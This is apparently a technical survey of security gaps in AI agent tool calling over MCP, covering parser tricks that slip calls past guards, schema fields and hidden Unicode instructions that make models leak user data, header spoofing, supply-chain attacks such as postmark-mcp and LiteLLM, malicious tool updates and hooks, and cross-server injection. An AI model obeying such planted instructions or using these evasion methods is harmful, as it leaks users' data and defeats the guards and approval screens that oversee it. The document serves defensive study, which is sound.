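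An attacker on the path can write any bytes. The researchers built three attacks that rely on this, and all worked. Besides the cancellation, they got a forbidden file name past a filter by writing one letter as a JSON escape, and they got an undeclared argument into a shell command. They fed the altered bytes straight to the guard, which is the most favorable case for an attacker. Software that parses and rewrites the call before it reaches the guard would remove a repeated name or an escape, although names that differ only in capitalization can survive. The parsers in these tests were real, but the researchers wrote the guards' policies themselves.

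An attacker who only writes a web page or document the model reads can do much less, because the models kept repeated and disguised names out of their calls, even when told to copy text byte for byte. The file-name attack also failed in all 100 calls that contained the attacker's file name.

Tools that accept JSON text inside an argument are the exception, because the models copied such text faithfully. When the copies were replayed, a name with different capitals led a Python guard and a Go executor to read different values in 82 of 84 calls, and an escaped file name passed a raw-text filter in 72 of 84. The risk is narrow for now, since only 24 of the 5,778 tools surveyed had descriptions that mentioned such an argument.

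A malicious server can use its own schema instead. In the researchers' test, the server offered a file-reading tool under its usual name, with the official schema plus one required field. A shared note contained an instruction to put the user's workstation name in that field. The guard still used the official schema, which did not forbid extra fields, so it checked and logged only the file path.

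The workstation name reached the attacker's server in 29 of 30 trials across three models. It reached the server in 23 of 30 trials when the requests were more neutral and did not tell the model to follow the note exactly. The researchers then added a field to each of ten τ-bench tools, and the user's email address leaked through that field in 133 of 150 attempts. Anthropic's classifier stopped the other 17, all requests to Claude Opus 5.5.

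This attack is the most worrying of the set because it needs neither a compromised gateway nor unusual JSON, though the user must have connected the malicious server. The guard in the test looked up approved schemas by tool name alone. A guard that also checked which server offered the tool should have detected the substitution.

### Fixes that moved the problem

The official MCP SDK for Go shows how hard these disagreements are to remove. According to *CVE-2026-27896 Detail* in the US National Vulnerability Database (NVD), versions before 1.3.1 ignored capitalization in field names, so a message could get past an intermediary that looked for the exact names. The developers switched to another parser, but according to OSV's *GHSA-q382-vc8q-7jhj* (2026), it treated a name followed by an invisible null character as identical to the name alone. If both appeared, the parser used the last one.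 Version 1.4.1 fixed this flaw.

Envoy AI Gateway had a related flaw until version 0.6.0, but it also rewrote the message. GitLab's *GHSA-4gph-2hhr-5mwg* (2026) describes a call with a permitted tool under `name` and a secret one under `Name`. The gateway chose the secret tool and sent the server a new, well-formed call to it, which even the strictest parser on the server would have accepted. A guard in front of the gateway would have had to reject the unfamiliar field, because ignoring it would have left it in the message for the gateway to read.

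The Envoy flaw is rated 3.7 out of 10 for severity and the second Go flaw 8.2, but the ratings use different versions of the scoring system, so they are not directly comparable. Neither rating can reflect what another company's guard does with the message, although the harm depends on that.

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz sent nine private reports to eight projects. Three concern deployed products in which the check and the action treat capital letters differently. The paper replaces component names with letters while the reports are open, so operators cannot yet tell whether they use an affected component.

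### Headers and body in MCP

Since July 2026, MCP has required the `Mcp-Method` and `Mcp-Name` headers, which by design repeat information from the body. A server can also mark simple arguments, such as a region, to be copied into their own headers. *A platform team's guide to MCP 7-28* (Körbächer, 2026) gives the example of a rule that limits a database tool to ten calls per customer per minute and blocks it in one region. A gateway can now enforce this rule by comparing headers.

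The danger is that a request's header and body may name different tools. *MCP goes stateless with headers. Do you need an MCP-native data plane?* (Posta, 2026) describes a gateway that permits only a harmless tool called `echo`. The server behind it also offers `printEnv`, which returns the server's environment variables, including any credentials. An attacker sends a request with `echo` in the header and `printEnv` in the body. If the gateway reads only headers, it forwards the request.

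Posta's example is sound, though Posta writes for agentgateway, a gateway that reads the body, and so has an interest in the conclusion. Posta also suggests that a prompt-injected agent could send such a request. This is less clear, because a conforming client copies the headers from the body, so the model would need some way to send its own HTTP requests.

Model Context Protocol requires the server to reject a request whose headers do not match its body, using HTTP status 400 and the error `HeaderMismatch`, code -32020. The server must respond the same way if a required header is missing. A gateway that reads only headers cannot compare them with the body, so its policy depends on the server behind it making this check.

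The proposal behind the rule, which the Model Context Protocol project keeps as a historical record, also forbids treating header values as trusted input for security-sensitive decisions. Rules like the regional block are hard to reconcile with this. They are reasonable as a first filter, but the server still has to verify the body and the caller's permissions.

Older protocol versions do not require the comparison. A server that still supports them may accept requests without the new headers, and a client using the November 2025 version could put any tool name in a header unchecked. Under the current specification, therefore, gateways that enforce policy on these headers "should" check the protocol version and reject requests with an older version or none. Körbächer recommends adding this check immediately, or sending older traffic to a component that reads the body. The client also writes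 the version header, so operators need to confirm that their servers implement the new revision.

A gateway can misread a call even when the header matches the body. Clients must use Base64, a way of writing any data in ordinary letters and digits, to encode names that contain characters outside plain ASCII. A rule about a region called São Paulo will never match unless the gateway decodes the header first. The specification does not appear to stop a client from encoding ordinary names too. If so, a gateway that compares undecoded names with a list of forbidden tools could let a forbidden tool through. A list of permitted tools would be safer, because the gateway would reject any name it did not recognize.

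### Text missing from the approval screen

A person who approves calls is also a guard, and relies on one component's parsing of the call. Showing the raw text instead would help little, because a repeated name or an escaped letter is easy to overlook. When the problem is in a tool definition, the person may be unable to see it at all.

*Unicode TAG-Block Concealment of Tool-Metadata Payloads in the Model Context Protocol* (Rashidi, 2026) examines a set of Unicode characters once meant for marking the language of a text. Each tag character corresponds to an ordinary one. The letter "e", for example, has the hexadecimal code 65, and its tag version has E0065. Terminals, chat windows and code editors generally display nothing for a tag character, but the model still receives it. A user could see and approve the description "Formats code neatly." while the model receives that sentence followed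 by hidden instructions.

Rashidi built a malicious server and tested eight ways of planting text in tool definitions and error messages. All eight got the text to the point where a client would pass it to the model. Four got past a keyword filter that had flagged none of 25 ordinary descriptions. Only the method using Unicode tag characters also hid the text from the approval view. The results were the same with three Python server libraries.

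The simulated approval view removed invisible characters, so this result was almost certain. Rashidi did not test the approval screens of real products or whether models follow the hidden instructions. The agreement between libraries adds little evidence, because each library only had to pass on a string. The study does establish that MCP will carry hidden text and does not require clients to display it.

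Rashidi proposes that approval screens either show a visible placeholder for each character they cannot display or refuse the definition. This should be easier than making parsers agree, because the same client controls both the screen and the text it sends to the model.

### Which remedies work

Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz tested several defences against an attacker who knows how they work. Checking the arguments against the schema stopped none of the four attack scenarios, because the altered calls were valid. Comparing the results of two parsers caught only the differences between those two. Having the guard parse the call but forward the original bytes also stopped nothing, since the executor parsed them again.

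In the design that worked, the guard parses the call once, including any JSON text inside it, and keeps only the fields in the approved schema. The executor runs the resulting call. If the executor is on another machine, the guard puts the call in a canonical form (one fixed way to write the same data), seals it together with its ID using a key both sides share, and sends it.

None of the 7,412 crafted inputs got through the design. That total overstates the test's difficulty, because in the main comparison only 361 of the inputs succeeded without any defence. Schema validation still let 352 of those through, and forwarding the original bytes let all 361 through. The design did not block any of the 1,120 ordinary calls.

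Deploying it would require the executor to cooperate and hold the key, and operators to mark the arguments that contain JSON text. No schema in the survey marked them. Without this marking, all 154 of the models' copied names and escapes got through.

The next table compares three simpler ideas. The researchers did not test re-checking at the executor as a separate defence, so that column is based on reasoning rather than measurement. The last two rows are also based on reasoning.

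| Gap | Strict parsing | One canonical form | Re-checking at the executor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated or disguised names | Closes it, unless an earlier component has rewritten the call | Closes it | Closes it |
| Escaped letters | No, since they are valid JSON | Closes it if the filter reads the canonical form | Closes it |
| Undeclared fields | Only if the schema forbids them | Only if the guard drops them | Not if the attacker runs the executor |
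| Swapped call IDs | No | Only if the seal covers the ID | Closes it if the check covers the call about to run |
| Headers that differ from the body | No | Only if the gateway also rewrites the headers | Closes it, as MCP requires |
| Hidden text in a definition | No | No | No |

Forbidding undeclared fields is probably the easiest improvement. Every schema in the survey accepted such fields at the top level. When the researchers changed the approved schemas to reject them, the guard denied all 207 calls that carried the malicious server's extra field.

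If the model provider signed the bytes of the original reservation call and the guard checked the signature, the guard would detect the gateway's rewrite. A signature would not help if the ambiguity was there before signing, as with JSON text that the model copied from a document. It also would not help if the guard signed the bytes it received, because the signature would be valid for both readings. To bind an approval to an action, the signature has to cover the parsed call that the executor will run. In MCP, signing only the body would also leave the headers unprotected. Rashidi points out that a correctly signed tool definition can still contain text that the user never saw.

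## Tools and packages that change after approval

Premise 4 is that the server and its tools are still the ones the user or an administrator approved. People usually approve a tool once, when they install it, and the agent may then call it for months. During that time the tool's author can release updates, sell the project or lose control of an account, and the agent framework will usually still treat the tool as approved.

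### Four things that approval can refer to

Someone who approves a tool may be relying on any of four things:

- **The publisher:** the person or company that releases the tool.
- **The package version:** a particular release, such as 1.0.15.
- **The tool definition:** the name, description and argument schema that the model reads.
- **The behaviour:** what the code does when the agent calls it.

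Users mostly care about the behaviour, but the other three are much easier to check. Each can stay the same while something else changes, as a mail server with a `search_mail` tool shows:

| What stays the same | What changes | How it could happen |
|---|---|---|
| Publisher | Version | The publisher releases an update, or a thief does so with the publisher's password |
| Version | Behaviour | A library that the server needs has a new release, and the next launch installs it |
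| Definition | Behaviour | New code in `search_mail` also copies each result to an outside address |
| Behaviour | Definition | The code runs the same searches, but a new sentence in the description tells the model to search for passwords |
| Version, definition and behaviour | Publisher | The author hands the project to a stranger, who has not released anything yet |

The change in the last row can be the start of an attack, even though it looks harmless. Kan, Luo and colleagues (2026) recall in *Beyond Prompt Injection* how an attacker became the maintainer of event-stream, a popular JavaScript package, and later added code to steal cryptocurrency. In the XZ Utils case, a maintainer spent about two years earning trust before putting a backdoor into a widely used Linux compression library.

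TLS does not prevent these changes, because it only protects a package on its way from the registry to the user's computer. If the registry holds a malicious update, the user downloads it intact.

### The postmark-mcp package

The owner of Postmark, a service for sending email from software, maintains an official MCP server on GitHub. In September 2025 an unrelated developer copied the official code and published it under the same name, postmark-mcp, on npm, the main registry for JavaScript packages. Koi, which sells software for vetting packages, discovered what the developer later did. According to Paubox, Postmark later said it had no connection with the npm package.

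The first 15 versions worked as advertised. Version 1.0.16, which The Hacker News (2025) dates to 17 September, added one line of code that blind-copied the developer on every email users' agents sent through the tool. These emails could include password resets, invoices and internal memos. The agent still got the usual confirmation that the message had been sent.

Koi's scanning software flagged the new version because its behaviour had changed, and Koi's researchers then found the line. Infosecurity Magazine's *Malicious AI Agent Server Reportedly Steals Emails* dates Koi's report to 25 September, eight days after the malicious release. The developer did not answer Koi's questions but deleted the package from npm. This prevented new downloads, but copies already installed would continue to forward their users' mail.

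Koi warns that a tool can be legitimate for months before it turns malicious, but this package seems to have had a much shorter history. Cybersecurity Help's *First malicious MCP server discovered stealing emails via rogue Postmark-MCP package* (2025) says the package was published on 15 September. If that is right, all 15 clean versions came out within about two days. A user who checked the package's age, or followed a link from Postmark's own website, would have had good reason to avoid the package.

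The number of victims is unknown. Koi estimates that the developer received 3,000 to 15,000 emails a day. It guesses that 20% of the 1,500 weekly downloads, or 300, are in active use, counts each as one organization, and assumes that each sends 10 to 50 emails a day. ThaiCERT's *Researchers Discover First Malicious MCP Server in Rogue Postmark-MCP Package* (2025) puts total downloads before the package's removal at just over 1,643. Scanners and mirror sites also download npm packages automatically, so the number of users could be far below 300.

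### The LiteLLM compromise of March 2026

Besides running as a relay, LiteLLM is a Python library that other software includes. In March 2026 attackers published two malicious versions of it on PyPI, the main registry for Python packages, without changing LiteLLM's source code. They got in through Trivy, a security scanner that LiteLLM used to check its own software:

1. On 19 March the attackers changed version labels, called Git tags, in the repository of a Trivy component so that they pointed to a malicious release, as Snyk's *How a Poisoned Security Scanner Became the Key to Backdooring LiteLLM* recounts.
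2. LiteLLM's build system ran the malicious scanner. It had not pinned Trivy to a version, according to Dholakia and Jaff (2026), in *Security Townhall Updates*.
3. All the build steps shared one environment, which also contained LiteLLM's long-lived credentials for publishing packages. The scanner could read them, and the attackers obtained them.
4. On 24 March the attackers uploaded version 1.82.7 directly to PyPI at 10:39 UTC. Version 1.82.8 followed at 10:52, in the timeline of Integrity360 (2026).

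LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) reports that the malicious code looked for environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords, Kubernetes tokens and SSH keys. The code encrypted what it found and sent it to a domain that resembled LiteLLM's own. Version 1.82.8 also added a file that Python runs whenever it starts, so the theft could begin even if nobody used LiteLLM.

That additional file led to the attack's discovery. It started a new Python process, which ran the file again and started another, until a developer's computer ran out of memory. The developer traced the problem to the newly installed package and published the findings. Integrity360 puts the discovery at 11:48 UTC. About an hour later, the attackers flooded the public discussion on GitHub with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it as "not planned".

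Accounts differ on how long the packages were available. LiteLLM says PyPI quarantined them after about 40 minutes, but this would put the quarantine before the discovery. lilMONSTER (2026), summarizing PyPI's own incident report, gives two hours and 32 minutes. Public alerts also give a quarantine time of 13:38 UTC, which would make it three hours. The longer figures are more plausible. LiteLLM itself tells anyone who installed the package before 16:00 UTC to check their version.

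lilMONSTER also mentions more than 119,000 downloads. This number may combine LiteLLM with Telnyx, a second package that PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes as part of the same campaign.

Some victims had never chosen to install LiteLLM, because an agent framework or MCP server could install it for them. Users of LiteLLM's official Docker image, which bundles the program with everything it needs, were not affected because its build instructions fixed the version of each package.

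### A signed malicious release in October

After March, LiteLLM isolated its build steps, pinned its build tools and began signing its Docker images. LiteLLM (2026) acknowledges that its own release pipeline still "built, signed and published" a malicious version, 1.107.0, on 21 October 2026.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026) traces the attack to the master key for an internal AI agent platform, which the company accidentally published in May. Staff removed the file but did not revoke the key. On 10 October an attacker used it to enter the platform, where the agents' GitHub access token belonged to an owner of all the company's repositories.

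The attacker redirected the release system to a malicious repository, started a release with one engineer's token and approved it with another's. Approval normally requires an account tied to a device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule a few days earlier to speed up releases. Someone with an owner's token could have removed the rule anyway.

The package was on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC. Martin (2026), in *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users*, reports that the cloud security company Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads. Within four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to.

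This time Docker users were at risk too. The labels `latest` and `main-stable` pointed to infected images until 14:20 UTC, according to *LiteLLM 1.107.0 war ein Credential-Stealer* (Cornelißen, 2026). Anyone whose server followed one of these labels could have received the malware without changing a setting.

The two attacks call for different checks. In March the attackers bypassed the build system, so a user who required proof that a package came from it could have rejected both versions. In October the same proof would have been valid because the official pipeline did the signing. LiteLLM has since stopped using a stored signing key, which makes key theft harder, but the October attacker did not need to steal a key.

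### Pinned servers with changing dependencies

A direct dependency is a package that a program lists by name, and a transitive dependency is one that another dependency needs. An MCP server may list only a few packages but end up with dozens. Authors often specify a range of versions, such as "version 2 or later", and the installer installs the newest release that fits. Installing the same server a day later can therefore bring in different code.

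A lockfile prevents this by recording the exact version of every package, direct and transitive, usually with a hash of each file. It works only if the installer reads it.

Corelight, a network security company, found an installer that did not keep a pinned MCP server's dependencies fixed. *Your pinned MCP server may not be as pinned as you think* (Zorz, 2026) describes an administrator's workstation in Corelight's lab, where an AI assistant started a server pinned to one release. Over five weeks, the server ran with 15 different sets of dependencies, although the configuration stayed the same. Of its 69 packages, 23 changed version, including the cryptography library and the MCP software development kit.

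The assistant started its servers with uvx, a launcher that downloads and runs a Python package with a single line of configuration. For one community server, uvx did not use the project's lockfile and resolved about 60 dependencies again whenever it rebuilt the environment. It reused a cached environment for most launches, but the cache contained 19 builds of the same release, about one every two days.

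If one of the server's dependencies had a malicious release for three hours, as LiteLLM did in March, roughly 6% of machines that rebuild every two days would rebuild during that window and install it. This assumes that the builds happen at random times and that the malicious version falls within the range the server accepts.

Corelight also reviewed 35 MCP servers from two vendor catalogues and its own lab. For 23 of them, the recommended installation method fetched dependencies from a public registry, either at every launch or at every installation or image build. Servers that fetch them only at installation or build are less exposed, since they may go months between downloads. The sample was small and not random, so it can't be used to estimate a rate for MCP servers in general, but it shows that the problem isn't limited to one careless project.

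In one week, the workstation's servers connected over 1,600 times to 11 management systems, including the firewall. Code in any of the servers' dependencies would have run with the same access. Zorz does not report that any of the changed packages was malicious.

### The tool update gap

Kan and colleagues use the term "tool update gap" for the difference between how agent frameworks first approve a tool and how they treat its updates. To measure it, they wrote a harmless tool that cleans up text, had it approved, and replaced it with a version that did the same job but also carried out an attack. The name, description and schema stayed the same, so the update did not change the tool information given to the model.

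They tested seven frameworks: Gemini CLI, Codex CLI, Claude Code, DeepSeek Harness, OpenCode, Pi and Goose. The update tried to send a file of fake credentials to a test server, place an unwanted order through a test service, or overwrite a research note. An attack counted only if independent evidence, such as the test server's records, confirmed the effect.

In the main experiment of 2,100 tasks, the attack succeeded every time, and users got the correct cleaned text in 99.6% of cases. The averages in the abstract are lower, at 97.6% for the attack and 95.9% for the user's task, presumably because they include tests with other models and tools.

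The 100% success rate is less surprising than it sounds, because the researchers installed the update themselves and the test software approved calls whenever a framework asked for permission. A program with permission to read a file can be expected to read it. The study doesn't measure how often users adopt malicious updates. Its more important finding is that the frameworks applied the old approval to the new code.

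The researchers also had a language model review each tool's code before its first use, which the frameworks do not do by default. This review rejected the malicious version in all 105 rounds where that version came first. Starting with a clean version helped the attacker a great deal, because nobody reviewed the second version.

Reviewing updates as well would be the obvious remedy, so Kan and colleagues tried several ways to do it:

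| Check on the update | Malicious updates | Legitimate updates |
|---|---|---|
| File similarity, strict limit | Blocked 3 of 3 | Blocked 22 of 40 |
| File similarity, loose limit | Blocked 1 of 3 | Blocked none of 40 |
| Review by a language model, readable code | Rejected 98.3% | Rejected none of 100 |
| Review by a language model, obfuscated code | Rejected 6.7% | Rejected 7 of 100 |
| Trial run in a sandbox | Flagged 30 of 30 | Flagged none of 30 |

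The similarity check uses a hash that gives similar files similar values. It allows an update if the new file's distance from the approved file is below a set limit. In the test, the harmless updates had distances from 1 to 221, and the three malicious ones had distances of 145, 156 and 233. Any limit low enough to block the malicious updates at 145 and 156 also blocks every update that added a feature, since those began at 173. A small change can do a lot of damage, as the single line in postmark-mcp did.

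Obfuscation, which makes code hard to read without changing what it does, defeated the language model's review. The attack then succeeded in 85.0% of tasks. Another scanner, NVIDIA's SkillSpector, rejected all three obfuscated attacks but also all 20 obfuscated legitimate updates. A company that doesn't need obfuscated tools could accept that tradeoff.

The sandbox did best because it observed what the code did. But the researchers built an update that detected the sandbox, ran harmlessly inside it and attacked during normal use. They also consider cost a limitation. In a test with long documents, an audit took just under two minutes and cost about 0.7 cents in model fees. That seems affordable for an organization that checks each update once for all its users, though covering more inputs and environments would take more runs.

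### Updates that add hooks

An attacker may be able to use hooks instead of changing a tool's code. Hooks are settings, supported by many agent frameworks, that make the framework run a command whenever a certain event occurs, such as the start of a session or a file edit. The model does not choose the command and may never see it. Plugins can include hooks, and *A Blind Trust, the Bloody Thrust* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies what happens when an update adds malicious hooks to a harmless plugin.

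In one demonstration, Claude Code loaded three new hooks after a plugin update without notifying the user or asking for approval. The researchers then carried out 1,000 test runs using 40 attacks, seven frameworks and five models or model services. They used fake data and counted a run as successful only if every planned effect occurred.

The attacks succeeded in 77.0% of runs, ranging from 52.5% for Claude Code to 92.5% for Hermes. No framework explicitly blocked an attack. Restrictions on the network or file system accounted for many of the failed attacks, which is probably why attacks that required remote control of the machine succeeded only 41.7% of the time on average.

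For three frameworks, including Claude Code and Codex CLI, the choice of model hardly affected the result. In a separate comparison on Claude Code, hooks that ran the harmful command directly succeeded in 46 of 50 cases, while hooks that only gave the model malicious instructions succeeded in 28. Training a model to refuse such instructions could reduce the success rate of the instruction-based hooks, but not of hooks that run the command directly.

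Existing scanners missed many malicious plugins. Microsoft Defender detected none of the 40 tested. Two rule sets that the researchers configured, one designed for hooks, detected 19 and 20. Together, the three scanners detected 21 and missed 19 (47.5%). None raised a false alarm on 40 harmless plugins, but the researchers had built those as simple test cases.

Like the tool update study, this one assumes that the user has installed the plugin and received the update. Its success rates therefore apply only to those users, and the overall chance of an attack also depends on how many people install the plugin.

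### Remote servers and stored tool lists

The operator of a remote MCP server can change the code behind `search_mail` without releasing a package. The user's installed files, lockfile and version numbers all stay the same. The operator can also run different code for a single customer.

The client can store a hash of each tool definition the user approved and compare it with a hash of the definition the server sends later. If the two differ, the client can ask the user to approve the tool again. This would stop an attack, often called a rug pull, in which the server's operator waits for approval and then adds instructions to the tool's description.

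Kan and colleagues tested rug pulls for comparison. The attacks succeeded in 20.2% of tasks on average, but results varied widely by framework. With the same model, Claude Code made the unwanted extra call in 297 of 300 tasks and OpenCode in none. The researchers suggest that the frameworks' own prompts may explain the difference. Users can't easily predict how a particular combination of model and framework will respond, so checking tool definitions is worthwhile despite the low average.

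A client that caches the tool list instead of requesting it before each call can't detect a change until it fetches the list again. The cached copy offers some protection in the meantime, because the model still receives the approved text. However, an administrator who checks that copy may wrongly conclude that the server has not changed.

Clients cannot rely on MCP's change notifications, because a malicious operator can choose not to send them. Fetching the tool list more often reveals changes sooner but also exposes the model to new text sooner, so the client needs to compare the new definitions with the approved ones before the model reads them.

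None of these checks would detect a remote server that starts copying mail without changing its tool definition. Signed attestations of the code a server runs could help if clients verified them and knew which code to accept. Otherwise, the user has to trust the operator or limit what the server can reach.

### What registries can check

A registry can verify which account uploaded a package, and it can withdraw a malicious version, as PyPI did within hours in both LiteLLM incidents. But it cannot tell whether whoever is using a valid credential is its rightful owner, and it cannot remove copies from users' machines. The postmark-mcp case also shows that a familiar name on a registry is weak evidence of who published the package.

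Registries can share warnings after a package is found to be malicious. OSV's *MAL-2025-47604* (2025), published the day after Koi's report, marks postmark-mcp as malicious from version 1.0.16 onwards, and a scanner that uses the database can look for installed copies. Catalogues can also check how servers install their dependencies. After Corelight contacted the maintainers and catalogues involved in its 23 cases, one company that hosts an exchange for AI agents added this check to its review, and a vendor began to repackage its server.

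Reviewing every update carefully would be much harder. Kan and colleagues cite an index of more than 177,000 community tools for MCP. If each were updated even a few times a year, there would be over a thousand updates to review every day.

### Pinning and the delay of security fixes

How much a pin protects depends on what it fixes:

| What the user pins | What can still change |
|---|---|
| The package name only | The version and all its dependencies |
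| A Git tag or Docker label | The code it points to, if someone moves the label |
| An exact version or the hash of the package | Dependencies, unless they are part of the same file |
| A lockfile with hashes, which the installer enforces | Anything the program downloads while running, and any remote service it uses |

Corelight tested the strictest of these options on five servers. It installed each from a lockfile with hashes, started it directly instead of through the launcher, and turned off update checks. In 457 launches over two weeks, the list of installed packages never changed.

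The main objection to pinning is that it also keeps out security fixes. When Corelight froze one community server, 40 of its packages were already older than the versions the launcher would have fetched that day, and some were important for security. LiteLLM (2026) warns that attackers with AI agents can use a public patch to work out immediately how to exploit the flaw, before users have upgraded. The company plans to release its most serious fixes early through a private registry, but users without access will have to wait for the public release.

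Pinning lets an administrator decide when to change versions, so it doesn't have to mean staying on old ones. James Lagermann, who ran Corelight's tests, checks the servers he maintains for known vulnerabilities every night and updates an affected server the next morning.

For routine updates, Dholakia and Jaff propose a cooldown, a waiting period before adopting a new release. A one-week cooldown would have avoided both LiteLLM compromises, since PyPI removed the packages the same day. It would have been a day too short for postmark-mcp, which took eight days to expose. A cooldown also depends on somebody examining the release in the meantime. Security companies that scan new packages can do this, but accidental discoveries like the one in March will be rarer if every user waits.

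Security fixes need faster approval than routine updates, and an attacker could exploit this by describing a malicious release as an urgent fix. Administrators should therefore look for a vulnerability record or other confirmation that does not come from the release itself. The October attacker controlled LiteLLM's repositories and could have written convincing release notes.

### Renewed consent

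Kan and colleagues argue that an approval should apply to the exact code that someone examined. If the code or one of its dependencies changes, the approval should lapse until somebody reviews the new version. Li and colleagues similarly recommend separate authorization for each changed hook.

Li and colleagues put the attack's success rate at 0%, down from 92.0%, for a framework in which new hooks cannot inherit a plugin's old approval. They arrived at 0% by reasoning that a hook can't run if the framework refuses to load it. The figure does not account for users who approve the new hook when asked.

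Many users probably would. Corelight's launcher produced a new build about every two days for one server, so someone with ten such servers could get around five prompts a day, nearly all for harmless changes. Lockfiles would sharply reduce the number of prompts, since the code would change only when an administrator updated it.

A prompt is also more useful when it describes what the change does. Users can judge "This plugin now wants to run a command whenever a session starts" more easily than "the hash of this package has changed." A prompt for postmark-mcp 1.0.16 would have resembled the hash message unless someone had first examined the code. In a company, it makes more sense to send such changes to an administrator who can run them in a sandbox than to the employee who wants to send an email.

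## Permissions passed along a chain of tool calls

Premise 5 is that a call carries only the authority the user meant it to have. A user who connects an agent to a mail server, a chat server and a calendar grants three separate permissions, but a single model decides how to use them all, and text from any of the three servers can affect that decision.

### How one server influences another

MCP keeps the servers' connections separate, but their output all goes into the model's context, the text the model reads before writing its next call. *TrustShiftProbe* (2026), a study of attacks by MCP servers, notes that hosts by default treat a server's response as trusted input, even though the servers are unverified third parties.

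A malicious or poorly protected server can change what an agent sends to a trusted server without connecting to it. *MCP-38* (2026), a catalogue of threats to MCP, calls this cross-server tool shadowing. For example, one server's tool description might include an instruction to add a blind-copy address to every email. If the model follows it, the genuine mail server sends the copies, much as postmark-mcp did, although nobody has altered the mail server's code.

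Maloyan and Namiot (2026), in *Breaking the Protocol*, tested such attacks with one compromised server among several. With two servers connected, the attacks succeeded 58.4% of the time, and with five, 78.3%. They also measured what isolation costs:

| Rule for data moving between servers | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No restriction | 61.3% | 94.2% |
| The user approves each transfer | 31.7% | 87.4% |
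| No transfers | 8.7% | 61.8% |

Banning data transfers between servers would block ordinary requests, such as posting a summary of an email to a chat channel. Asking the user first, the default in the paper's proposed AttestMCP extension, keeps most of the usefulness, but nearly a third of the attacks still succeed. Instructing the model not to pass data between servers without confirmation reduced the attack success rate only to 47.2%.

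The percentages may not apply to current agents, because the models tested were Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. The paper also reports that cross-server attacks succeeded only 19.7% of the time when the same tools ran as direct function calls without MCP, and it attributes the difference to MCP's lack of isolation. That claim is hard to accept without more explanation, since direct function calls also put every tool's output into one context.

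### A confused deputy with two servers

A confused deputy is a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it for someone else. Norm Hardy described the original case in 1988. A compiler had permission to write to a protected folder, and a user made it overwrite the billing file there by naming that file as its output file. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes the equivalent for agents, in which an agent uses authority it was given in a way that was not intended.

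Suppose an agent uses one MCP server to look up venues in a public directory and another to read and send the user's mail. The user asks for a venue's opening hours. An attacker has edited the venue's entry to include an instruction to find the latest contract in the user's mail and send it to an outside address. If the model obeys, the following happens:

| Step | Credential used | Check that passes |
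|---|---|---|
| 1. The agent looks up the venue | The user's token for the directory server | The token is valid and names the directory server |
| 2. The directory server returns the entry with the attacker's instruction | The directory server's TLS certificate | The certificate matches the server's address |
| 3. The model calls `search_mail` | None | The tool exists and the arguments fit its schema |
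| 4. The client sends the call to the mail server | The user's token for the mail server | The token is valid and names the mail server |
| 5. The mail server searches the mailbox | The mail server's own token for the mailbox | The token permits reading |
| 6. The model calls `send_mail` with the contract and the outside address | The two tokens from steps 4 and 5 | Both are valid, and the mailbox token permits sending |

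All the checks work correctly, but none verifies that the user wanted to send the contract. The directory server never contacts the mail server or sees its tokens. A confirmation prompt before step 6 could stop the attack if the user noticed the unfamiliar address.

*Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) describes a similar path, in which an agent that should only summarize invoices passes an attacker's payment request to a finance agent. The last service can authenticate its caller but cannot detect that text in an email prompted the call. The paper adds that a model's decisions are probabilistic and depend on the prompt, unlike those of the deputy in the classic case. A model that ignores a planted instruction in one test may therefore follow it in another.

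Agent frameworks often don't check whether each tool call is authorized. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) audited the public code of LangChain/LangGraph, LlamaIndex and Stripe's toolkit for connecting agents to payments. All three let developers restrict which tools or actions an agent has, but by default none checks the values in each call against a policy before running it. In a demonstration with a mock merchant account, LangChain ran a call that changed the payout account to an attacker's.

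Mellafe Zuvic's own tool, ScopeGate, refused the same call because the new account was not on the operator's approved list. The list has to come from outside the model, or an attacker who can influence the call could influence the list too. ScopeGate also stopped all 48 crafted attempts to bypass it, although an earlier run of these tests had exposed a flaw that Mellafe Zuvic then fixed. This kind of check suits payout accounts, which a company can list in advance, but it would be much harder to list everyone an employee might need to email.

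### Why servers must not forward tokens

In step 5, the mail server uses its own token for the mailbox. A simpler design would forward the token it received from the client, but MCP forbids this. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* calls the practice token passthrough and gives several reasons against it:

- The mail service may apply limits or filters that depend on who a token is for, and a forwarded token can bypass them.
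- The mail service's logs may attribute requests to the wrong party, which makes an incident harder to investigate.
- Someone with a stolen token could use the MCP server as a proxy to extract data.
- If several services accept the same token, an attacker who breaks into one of them can use it at the others.

Audience-bound tokens address the last problem. A token's audience is the service meant to accept it, and MCP servers must reject tokens issued for any other service. If a server needs data from another service, it must use a separate token from that service's authorization server. The client names the audience in the `resource` parameter, but Model Context Protocol notes that this binds the token only if the authorization server supports the parameter.

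The best-practices document also describes a confused deputy that arises during login. It affects an MCP server that uses one client ID with a third-party service on behalf of all its own clients:

1. A user connects normally and approves access. The third-party service stores a cookie in the browser to remember that the user has approved this client ID.
2. An attacker registers a new client with the MCP server, gives their own website as the redirect address, and sends the user a login link.
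3. The user clicks the link. The third-party service finds the cookie and skips its approval page.
4. The MCP server sends an authorization code to the attacker's website, and the attacker exchanges it for a token.

Zhou and colleagues found many OAuth servers with weak registration checks, but a victim of the simpler attack on those servers at least sees an approval page. In this case the victim may not see one, so the MCP server must show its own approval page for each new client before it contacts the third-party service.

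### When the agent holds every permission

Audience binding would not have protected the contract, because every token in the table went to the right service. A token's audience limits where it works and its scope limits the operations it allows, but neither records why the user granted the token. An agent with valid tokens for all of a user's services can therefore misuse any of those tokens without forwarding or stealing one.

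The agent would be safer if it had no access to mail while looking up a venue. *DelegateGuard* (2026) develops this idea for agents that delegate work to other agents. Software converts the user's request into a grant that covers only certain purposes, kinds of data, operations and destinations. An agent can narrow the grant before passing it on but cannot add to it. A grant for looking up opening hours would not allow the agent to email the contract.

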